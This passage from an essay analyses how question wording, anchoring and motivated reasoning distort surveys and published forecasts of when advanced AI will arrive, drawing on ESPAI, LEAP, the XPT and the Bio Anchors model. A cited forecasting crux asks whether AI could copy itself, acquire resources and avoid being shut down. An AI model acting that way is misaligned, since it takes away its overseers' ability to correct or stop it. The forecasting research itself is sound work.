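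The choice between tasks and occupations matters more. A respondent whose HLMI forecast is later than about 85 percent of the others still expects an even chance of it within 50 years, while the median respondent on full automation says 70 years. For a single occupation, retail sales, the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities can alone outweigh most of the disagreement among respondents. The median respondent given fixed years put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do that job by 2043, while about 85 percent of those given fixed probabilities reached 50 percent by then or earlier.

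Adamczewski proposes combining the answers on HLMI and full automation with equal weight because he considers them two framings of one question. He also replaces the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year with the median. His combined forecast reaches a probability of 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. The team's original curve for HLMI reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110.

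The choice between mean and median matters most when opinion splits into two groups. Adamczewski found that a large group of respondents gave full automation by 2080 or 2100 a probability near zero, and another large group gave it a probability near 100 percent. If 51 people out of 100 answer near zero and 49 answer near 100 percent, the median is near zero. If two people then move from the low group to the high one, the median jumps to nearly 100 percent, while the mean rises by only about two points. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement over the mean.

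Adamczewski is more confident about changing the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One person put a 90 percent chance at 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points, but the group forecast hardly changed. The team's wording of the question and its way of combining the milestones affect the forecast much more than its choice of curve.

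Reporting two dates also lets readers choose between them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation, six gave only the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, and one gave both. He worries that readers will pick whichever result fits their preconceptions, which would be a form of self-confirmation. Seven articles are too few to establish this. A simpler explanation is that the writers took the first date they saw, since the survey paper's abstract mentions HLMI first.

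### The slowest of three scenarios

A question can suggest a reference point without giving a year. One question in LEAP, the panel the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), described three scenarios for AI in 2030, each with a different speed of progress. Critics objected that even the slowest scenario was ambitious.

If they are right, a panelist who expects less progress than the slowest scenario has no suitable option, so the results will overstate the progress she expects. Her belief hasn't changed, so this isn't anchoring. But the scenarios could anchor a panelist without a firm view. He might assume that the organisers had chosen a reasonable range, take the slowest scenario as the least progress that informed people expect, and raise his own forecast.

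The institute could separate the two explanations by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with less progress. If the original options only lacked a place for skeptics, the new option should draw answers only from the slowest original scenario. If the options also acted as anchors, answers should shift away from the two faster scenarios as well.

The dispute also exposed an error in how the institute described the results. Panelists had forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute described these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios, and later corrected this.

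The share of a panel expected to vote for a scenario can be very different from the probability that the scenario will win a majority. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will fall between the middle and fastest scenarios, and that 30 percent of the panel will vote for the fastest. She thinks there is no chance that the fastest scenario will win a majority. Another panelist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that everyone will vote for the fastest scenario and a 70 percent chance that no one will. His average forecast of the vote share is also 30 percent, and in his case it equals the probability of a majority. A reader who sees only the shares can't tell these beliefs apart. Reading the shares as probabilities would be a mistake even if no panelist had anchored on anything.

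### When examples supply the numbers

The largest wording effect in this field is on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, not on forecasts of when milestones will arrive. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about this risk in different ways, and Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. People gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

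The examples may have worked as anchors, but they may also have taught people how to express a very small chance. Someone asked for a percentage might choose 1 percent as the smallest natural answer, even if she thinks the risk is one in a million. After seeing examples of long odds, she can give a figure closer to what she believes. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to AI researchers, but that training in mathematics may make them less susceptible. The size of the effect can't carry over to timeline forecasts, because most people making them aren't choosing between one in a hundred and one in a million.

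ESPAI's own questions about extinction produced much smaller differences. In 2023, one group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, giving a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, giving a mean of 19.4 percent and a median of 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The same reversal appeared in 2022. Neither question mentioned a number that could serve as an anchor, so naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

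Some changes in wording have no detectable effect. When Grace's team asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, they gave half the respondents an extra example, about biases in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

### What randomising and averaging can repair

Researchers can measure the effect of a question's wording by randomising it, but they can't tell from this which version is right. Grace's team gives the two framings equal weight. If fixed years make forecasts too late by $a$ years and fixed probabilities make them too early by $b$ years, the midpoint is wrong by $(a-b)/2$ years, so the errors cancel completely only if $a=b$. For HLMI in 2023, fixed probabilities gave 17 years and fixed years gave 34. Their midpoint is 25.5, close to the 24 years that the team got by averaging the full curves. If 17 years was right, averaging made the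 forecast worse.

Averaging the same mixture of framings in every round still helps in practice, because it keeps a shift caused by question wording from looking like a response to news about AI. If the team had dropped the fixed-years framing after 2022, the 2023 forecast would have been about seven years earlier for that reason alone, which is more than the five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

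Comparing rounds within one framing is safer still. Grace and colleagues tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents given fixed probabilities, and found it significant for both HLMI and full automation. Even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts from 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so the framing did not cause the move toward earlier dates. But researchers can't assume that wording always shifts answers by the same amount, because the gap between HLMI and full automation shrank from 104 years to 69 between the same two rounds.

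Averaging across milestones is harder to defend. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation are the same event, Adamczewski's 2073 is a reasonable compromise between two ways of asking about it. If respondents thought of full automation as happening after employers adopt the machines, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski replies that the original team already combines answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions despite the large difference between them, and that readers will remember a single date whether or not the researchers provide one. He would rather give readers two points on the combined curve, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

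Random assignment also can't correct a bias that every version of the question shares. And since each ESPAI respondent sees only one framing, none of them has to reconcile the answers that different framings produce. A survey team could ask respondents for the years by which they think HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and later ask them for the probability that it arrives within 30 years. If a respondent's answers conflicted, the team could show her both and ask which she believes. These choices might still be wrong, but they would show which framing people prefer once they notice the conflict.

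## Anchoring on one's own earlier forecast

A forecaster who answers a question a second time may start from her first answer and adjust too little. But she could also give a similar answer without recalling the old one, because she still holds the beliefs that produced it. Two surveys have repeated a long-range question about AI with the same people.

### Forty-nine researchers after three years

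In late 2019, Baobao Zhang's team contacted all 352 researchers who had answered the first ESPAI round in spring 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 84 replied and that the team could match 49 people's new HLMI forecasts to their 2016 ones. Each of the 49 got the same question in the same framing both times. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, then took the median of each curve parameter to get a group forecast.

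The group's median year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Its 10 percent year moved from 2037 to 2042, and its 90 percent year from 2105 to 2134. The 14-year shift in the median is more than waiting alone would explain. A little over three years had passed, so a forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI would have moved the median later by the same amount, and one who judged only by how long the wait had already been would have moved it almost seven years later.

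But the sample was only 49 people, and in the team's randomisation test, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A sample this small also can't rule out a real shift of several years, so the result doesn't show that the researchers' forecasts stayed the same.

The median answers to each question give a more detailed picture. Twenty-seven of the researchers named years and 22 named probabilities.

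| Question about HLMI | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The researchers who named years showed no consistent change (p = 0.86), while those who named probabilities became more skeptical (p = 0.03). Both groups had seen the same three years of AI research, so real news should have changed both groups' forecasts. The skeptical shift might be due to chance, since doubling its p-value to allow for the two tests brings it to 0.05.

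All of these questions count years from the day of the survey, so people could anchor on either the number they gave before or the date it implied. Someone who said 47 years in 2016 was predicting 2063. In 2019, she would say about 44 years if she anchored on the date, or 47 again if she anchored on the number, which would move her predicted date to about 2066. The answers of 27 people vary far too much to show which kind of anchoring occurred.

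The answers from researchers who gave probabilities don't fit either kind of anchoring. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. Anyone whose view hadn't changed should therefore have given a slightly higher probability in the second survey, but the median fell by more than half.

Few people would remember after three years that they had said 47, and the survey wording the team published contains no reminder. If these researchers had given the same answers twice, stable beliefs would have been a more likely reason than remembering their earlier answers.

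### What single researchers did

The medians don't show how any one researcher's forecast changed, and the team doesn't list individual forecasts of HLMI. But the team also asked about nearer milestones, such as writing a bestseller, and gave each returning researcher the same milestones as in 2016. For ten combinations of milestone and question framing, only one returning researcher answered, so the published summary is that person's own answer.

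| Milestone | Answer in 2016 | Answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance** | | |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 100, 200, 300 | 2, 5, 10 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 20, 50, 100 | 20, 70, 120 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 1, 5, 10 | 5, 10, 20 |
| **Chance within 10 years** | | |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 20% | 60% |
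| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 0% | 25% |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a typical human | 75% | 99% |
| Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 1% | 10% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 0% | 10% |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 90% | 99% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 20% | 10% |

Nobody in the table repeated all their old numbers. The largest change came from a researcher who first gave even odds of reaching the Putnam competition milestone within 200 years, and three years later gave even odds of reaching it within 5. That researcher may have seen a great deal of progress in mathematics, or one of the two answers may have been careless. The ten cases may come from fewer than ten people, since each researcher forecast three milestones. They are not a representative sample, but they show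 that some AI researchers will drop an old forecast entirely.

Returning researchers' forecasts for the nearer milestones did not clearly move earlier, although forecasts in a larger sample did. Between the 2016 respondents and a new group of researchers in 2019, the date by which a milestone was given a 50% chance moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones. Among the returning researchers, it moved earlier for only 8 of the 18. Tested together, the returning researchers' milestone forecasts did not change significantly, but those who answered with years gave later dates than before (p = 0.04).

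This looks like what self-anchoring would produce. The newcomers, who had no previous answer to start from, gave earlier dates, while the returning researchers mostly didn't. A change in the question complicates the comparison with 2016. In 2016, researchers forecast when a milestone would be feasible for a leading laboratory, and in 2019 they forecast when someone would achieve it and make it public. A later date in 2019 may therefore reflect only the expected delay between feasibility and a public result. However, both groups answered the 2019 version, so the new wording can't explain why they differed.

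The small number of returning researchers can probably explain these results. Between one and ten of them answered about each milestone, and with so few people, the method of combining answers can reverse the result. Five of them forecast when an AI system would work out the equations governing a virtual world. Their combined date moved 12 years earlier, from 2046 to 2034, using the median of the curve parameters, but 22 years later, from 2022 to 2044, using the average of their probabilities. Eight milestones moved earlier under the first method and six under the second. Anchoring would have kept the returning researchers near their old dates, but many of their dates moved later.

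### LEAP's question about 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute has a better design for measuring individual updates. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked LEAP panelists about the same year: how large would AI's impact on society be by 2040? Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

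The question is about how much impact AI will have had by a given date, not when a milestone will arrive. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so the probability of level 9 or above by 2040 is close to a forecast of transformative AI by then. Experts gave this an average probability of 32 percent in the first round and 35 percent in the second.

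By Bayes' rule, a single forecaster who made that move would have treated nine months of news as only 1.14 times as likely if AI will have such an impact by 2040 as if it won't. That seems a weak reaction, but the average may combine large moves in both directions.

The institute also calculated each person's expected level (the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities) and compared the results for people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

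| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Seventy-four percent of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15 percent rose by more than one level, and 11 percent fell by more than one level. One level is a wide band, so the 74 percent is weak evidence that most people stuck to their earlier answers.

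Suppose a panelist first gave 60 percent to level 7, 30 percent to level 8 and 10 percent to level 9. Nine months later she gives those levels 20, 40 and 30 percent, and level 10 the remaining 10 percent. Her probability of level 9 or above has risen from 10 to 40 percent, a large change of mind about transformative AI. But her expected level has risen only from 7.5 to 8.3, so the institute would count her among the 74 percent.

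The levels that panelists thought most likely changed more visibly than their averages. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

Small revisions wouldn't prove anchoring either, because there is no agreed estimate of how much the news between summer 2025 and spring 2026 should have raised the expected impact of AI in 2040. The two rounds also provide only one revision per person, and testing whether successive revisions go in the same direction requires at least two.

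Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Superforecasters may be less attached to their old answers, or they may have had more to correct in response to the same news because they started lower. They may also have moved toward the experts because the institute had published the first-round results in November 2025. The public's small change could also come from anchoring, or people who follow AI less closely may not have heard the news.

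LEAP panelists have more reason than most survey respondents to remember their answers. Across the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their forecasts that averaged 92 words. Superforecasters wrote more than experts and also changed their answers more, which gives no support to the idea that writing long explanations makes people less willing to change their forecasts. However, the two groups differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question.

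The interpretation also depends on whether panelists could see their old forecasts, which the institute's report on the second round doesn't specify. A panelist who sees "7.5" on the screen has an exact number to adjust from, while one who doesn't must rebuild her answer from memory and her current beliefs.

### Forecasters who publish their dates

Some well-known forecasters have published dates for AGI more than once since 2023. During 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, most who revised their dates moved them later, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. In the first four months of 2026, everyone in this group who revised their date moved it earlier.

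Anchoring produces runs, in which one person revises their forecast in the same direction several times in a row. The typical forecaster here moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. These forecasters did move together within each period, but that is a similarity between people rather than a run in one person's forecasts.

Strong anchoring would make such reversals unlikely. If a forecaster moves only halfway to the date the evidence warrants at each revision, and she has just moved her forecast four years earlier, it is still four years too late. She would next move it later only if new evidence moved the warranted date more than four years later. So either the news in 2025 pointed to much later dates, or these forecasters had mostly adjusted to the earlier news by then.

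The published dates are too sparse to decide between these. They fall into only about four periods between 2023 and April 2026, so someone who moved her date slightly every month through 2024 appears to have made a single revision. More frequent records would help, and the AI Futures Project (2026), where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. In the first three months after it released its current model, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

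Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, but this is not independent evidence because both forecasters gave the same reasons. These included results for newly evaluated AI models and a revised set of test tasks from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. If ten forecasters revised independently, each as likely to move earlier as later, there would be a 1 in 512 chance of all ten moving the same way, but such agreement would be unsurprising if they were all reacting to the same test results.

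A forecaster who still believes the date she gave in 2023 has little reason to publish it again, so people who never change their minds will mostly be missing from the record. This makes forecasters as a group look more responsive than they are. Dates can also shift because definitions change. If someone first gives a date for AI that can do almost all cognitive work, and later a date for AI that can replace programmers, her date may move earlier without any change in her views.

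### Updating on questions that resolve

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared how forecasters updated with how accurate they were, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. They measured how often each forecaster updated, how large the updates were, and how often the forecaster actively re-entered the same probability, which they called "confirmation propensity". This is different from confirmation bias, because someone can re-enter a number after weighing the evidence fairly.

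The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less accurate ones tended either to re-enter their initial forecasts or to change them rarely and by a lot. Re-entering a forecast was therefore a sign of weaker forecasting, as we would expect if some of the people who did it were anchored.

Small updates, however, were a sign of skill. Forecasters who made them had started with more accurate forecasts, so they had less to correct. A LEAP panelist who moves by a tenth of a level may be anchored, or she may have been nearly right the first time. Researchers can eventually tell which when the question is political, but they can't yet tell for forecasts about AI in 2040.

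Philip Tetlock tested this more directly in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts in advance how likely certain events would be if their own view of a situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. Once the outcome was known, he asked how confident they still were. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert's confidence should have changed, given their earlier estimates. Experts whose predictions had failed lowered their confidence by less than this amount. The shortfall was larger among experts who explained most things with one big idea than among those who drew on many.

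This is the best evidence that knowledgeable people under-react when events go against a view they already hold. It doesn't show that anchoring is the reason, because an expert who makes excuses for a failed prediction will also adjust too little. The result also doesn't apply to all forecasters, since the volunteers Augenblick and Rabin studied adjusted their probabilities too much. This may be because Tetlock's experts had a theory to defend, while the volunteers were competing for accuracy on many separate questions. AI researchers who have argued publicly for a timeline may be more like Tetlock's experts, but nobody has yet repeated his method with them.

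### Showing people their earlier answers

Neither the 2019 survey team nor the Forecasting Research Institute reports varying whether people saw their old answers. A survey team could easily do this by showing a random half of a panel their previous forecasts before asking again.

The results would need careful interpretation, because the half who saw their old answers would probably stay closer to them even without anchoring. People who answer a difficult question twice rarely give exactly the same numbers, and seeing the old answer removes some of this accidental variation.

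The average change would help to tell whether a reminder causes anchoring or only removes noise. Suppose the expected level rises by 0.3 on average among people who don't see their old answers. If it also rises by 0.3 among those who do see them, but with less scatter between individuals, the reminder has only removed noise. If it rises by 0.15, the reminder has halved their response to the news, as anchoring would. The researchers still wouldn't know which average was closer to the warranted change, since people without a reminder might be overreacting.

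This would take a large panel. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the shares of LEAP participants who moved by more than one level suggest a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 0.3 to 0.15, a team would need around 550 people in each half, for a total of about four times the 264 matched experts and superforecasters.

Asking the 2040 question a third time would be cheaper and would give LEAP a second revision for each person. But accidental variation distorts the test for runs as well. If a panelist's second answer happens to be too high, her first revision will be upward and her second will probably be downward. In a panel whose answers varied only by accident, successive revisions would have a correlation of −0.5. Anchoring pushes the correlation up, so the two effects could cancel and leave it near zero even in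 a strongly anchored panel. The institute could estimate the accidental variation by asking some panelists the same question twice within a few weeks, when little has happened in AI, without showing them their first answers.

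## Reading new evidence to fit the forecast already held

A forecaster can keep an old date without remembering the number she gave, because she decides what each new result means. Suppose she thinks HLMI has a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and a colleague thinks it has a 20 percent chance. An AI system then sets a record on a test of machine-learning research. She thinks AI will soon speed up its own development, so she judges the score twice as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. He notices that the developers had to tune the system heavily and that it still can't plan a project, so he judges the score half as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, she moves to 82 percent and he moves to 11 percent, so the same record makes each of them more confident in their original view.

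Neither forecaster has broken the rule. But if a record score makes the one who expects a late date think early arrival is less likely, a poor score would have had to make him think it more likely. If he would have taken a poor score as support for a late date too, he is fitting the evidence to his forecast. Nobody can check this afterwards unless he said beforehand how he would interpret a poor score.

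### Defences against unwelcome results

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock measured how little experts updated after failed predictions and listed seven defences they gave. They said that the conditions for their forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the predicted outcome had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. Others said that politics is too unpredictable for one wrong forecast to count, that theirs was the better mistake to make, or that an unlikely event had simply occurred. Any of these defences can be true, but they become self-confirmation when a forecaster uses them only against results she dislikes.

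Forecasters choose which evidence to consider before they interpret it. Tetlock's experts couldn't choose, because he confronted them with the outcome. The item on his list closest to this kind of selection is the claim that the subject is too unpredictable, which lets a forecaster set aside a whole class of evidence. Hadshar reports that in the XPT, teams arguing for early dates cited the latest language models, while teams arguing for late dates cited the failed predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others. Some participants thought AI would struggle to generalise from one task to another. Others responded by citing Gato, a 2022 system that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. All of this evidence was relevant, but a forecaster who collected only the half that supported her date would become surer of it.

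A forecaster who can't deny a result can still question the test, which is Tetlock's defence about unmet conditions. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, one participant said that AI systems could score highly on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning research tasks, by training for the test without gaining broad skills. Another expected to learn little from a high score because superhuman coding was already "essentially the baseline scenario". A high score could therefore leave both a skeptic's and an enthusiast's forecasts unchanged. But both participants gave their reasons before seeing the score, so neither was making an excuse.

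People worried about AI also raise doubts about unwelcome results. After the XPT's superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk, critics said the forecasters had spent too little time on the subject and had talked to the wrong experts. These complaints were reasonable, but they were also self-confirming if the same critics would not have made them about high estimates.

A forecaster can accept a result in full and still keep her date by changing what has to happen for the forecast to come true. Of the defences Tetlock describes, "almost right" is the closest to this. A person who predicted AGI by now can say that today's systems nearly qualify, and then loosen the definition until they do. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder earlier, partly because he reduced the length of task he thought such a system must handle from three years to one. He disclosed the change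 and may have been right to make it, but that part of the shift did not reflect any improvement in AI systems.

Skeptics can hold on to a late forecast by raising the standard for what counts as transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that a group of skeptics gave a median forecast of a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Yet their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The forecasts are consistent because they concern different events, but a skeptic who treats the later event as the one that matters may see no reason to revise when the earlier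 one happens.

Tetlock calls the "right but early" defence "just off on timing". During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later but kept their account of how AI would automate AI research. Among sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the dominant approach to AI was running into its limits. Much stronger models followed. When news outlets reported in late 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains, he presented the reports as confirmation of his argument. Marcus can answer that he was writing about problems with reliability and reasoning, which greater scale had not fixed.

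Being early should cost a forecaster some confidence in the theory behind the date. Suppose she is 60 percent confident in a theory that gives automated programming an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that the rival theory gives it 5 percent. If 2027 ends without it, her confidence in her own theory should fall to

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.5}{0.6\times 0.5 + 0.4\times 0.95} = 0.44$$

A forecaster whose predicted date passes without transformative AI may reasonably keep her theory and move the date. But if she was 60 percent confident in the theory before the miss and still is afterward, she has treated the miss as if it carried no information.

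### Four months of paid argument

A long debate with well-informed opponents should reveal whether forecasters tend to read evidence in their own favor. The XPT had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise once more. The organisers paid bonuses for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, as well as prizes for good reasons.

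The XPT was mostly about catastrophic risk, but two of its questions were about timelines. The first was about the date of "advanced AI". Over the tournament, the standard deviation of forecasters' median dates fell by 38 percent among superforecasters and rose by 35 percent among AI experts. The second was about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The standard deviation there fell by 42 percent among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person with an unusual answer could account for the increases.

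Superforecasters could also have come to agree with each other without moving closer to the AI experts. At the end, the experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060.

Experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

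Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation and had little fear of embarrassment because the answers were so far off. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

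That is suggestive, but each finding has another possible explanation. Someone may sincerely think AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable, so her forecasts would be extreme only in the long run. She may overestimate other people's concern because she mostly talks to people who share it. About 42 percent of the XPT's experts and 9 percent of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which many people worry about AI. Both findings also concern people who were alarmed about AI, so we can't tell from them whether skeptics were also looking for confirmation.

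Participants gave more ordinary explanations for the lack of movement. In comments on the announcement, some described losing motivation, waiting more than a week for replies, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One doubted that written comment threads suited complicated arguments, and another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

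People who already knew the subject may also have heard the arguments before. Someone who has heard an argument and taken it into account shouldn't change her estimate when she hears it again. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause extinction. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and the expert group was tiny, but we would expect this pattern if arguments change people's estimates mainly on first hearing, or if the experts were simply stubborn.

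### Opponents looking for what would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics read, wrote and talked on video calls. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

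This project was also chiefly about risk. Its main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups closed a fifth of the gap between them in percentage points, but only 8 percent of it on the log-odds scale, where a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts as large. Even the 8 percent figure overstates how much they persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

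Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have kept the groups from agreeing, since the Forecasting Research Institute reports that each could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the concerned group's own summary opened with the claim that human survival requires many things to go right, and a commenter noticed that the skeptics' summary of that group's arguments left this out.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the risk. The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

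This is not necessarily a sign of bias, because the two groups disagreed mostly about later events. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30 percent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045, and the skeptics expected this about four centuries later. If the two sides' theories lead to similar predictions for 2030, no result from that year should change either side's views much. The institute also points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a highly informative near-term question, since they would already have used it to reduce their disagreement.

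Some readers took the project's result as evidence that arguments about AI risk fail to persuade careful people. The most common objection is that the organisers picked people for their extreme views, so the skeptics had been selected for skepticism. One of the two domain experts in the skeptical group agreed that selection weakens the result but thought it was still informative, since people who start with low estimates could have raised them by a few points after finding holes in their own reasoning. Another commenter noted that the XPT's superforecasters, who weren't chosen for skepticism, hadn't moved much either.

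Selection explains the large initial gap between the groups better than it explains why the gap persisted. It also limits what the result implies for other forecasters, because people with strong views may be harder to persuade than people with moderate ones. Scholars in other fields don't readily abandon their theories in adversarial collaborations either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent described some updating, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify.

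### Models with adjustable inputs

A forecaster who builds a model has to write down her assumptions, which should make it harder to read the evidence in favor of the forecast she already holds. But she still chooses the inputs and can see the date they produce, so she can adjust them until the date matches that forecast.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Let $R$ be the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms, and $a(t)$ the fraction of $R$ still required in year $t$ after algorithms have improved. Training becomes affordable when

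$$\text{dollars}(t)\times\text{operations per dollar}(t) \;\ge\; R\times a(t)$$

Cotra estimated $R$ from six comparisons with biology. The raw figures range from about $10^{24}$ operations, the number a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about $10^{41}$, the number all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Nobody knows which comparison is right, so she weighted them by judgment. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every four years, raising $R$ a thousandfold delays the forecast date by twelve years.

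The forecast also depends on the other inputs. Hadshar reports that the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's estimates of $R$ but replaced some of her other inputs with the XPT superforecasters' medians. This lowered the probability that the computation would be affordable by 2050 from about 46 percent to about 20 percent and moved the median date to around 2080.

With superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a probability of about 35 percent for transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.8 percent. The direct question was about economic growth rather than computation, and the superforecasters had never endorsed the model. Still, someone who knows both numbers can cite whichever one supports the forecast she already holds.

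In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Some of her reasons came from events, including continued progress as AI models grew. Others came from rethinking the problem. She now pictured transformative AI as a system that could automate much of AI research, mainly by programming, and she thought developers could train it on shorter tasks, which would take less computation. Reasons that come from rethinking are harder to judge, because a forecaster can reconsider a problem at any time and often reaches the conclusion she expected. Cotra published her reasons separately, so readers could accept some and reject others.

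According to a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, most of the model's assumptions had held up well, and its date was too late mainly because its estimate of algorithmic progress was too slow. If so, a forecaster could have had the right structure and still been wrong by decades because of one input. Cotra had said she expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term and understate it in the long term.

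The forecasts published with Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* relied more on recent trends. One model extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. In 2025, a physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal argued that this assumption had little support in the data and largely determined the result.

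The arithmetic bears out the second complaint. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the time for infinitely many doublings is

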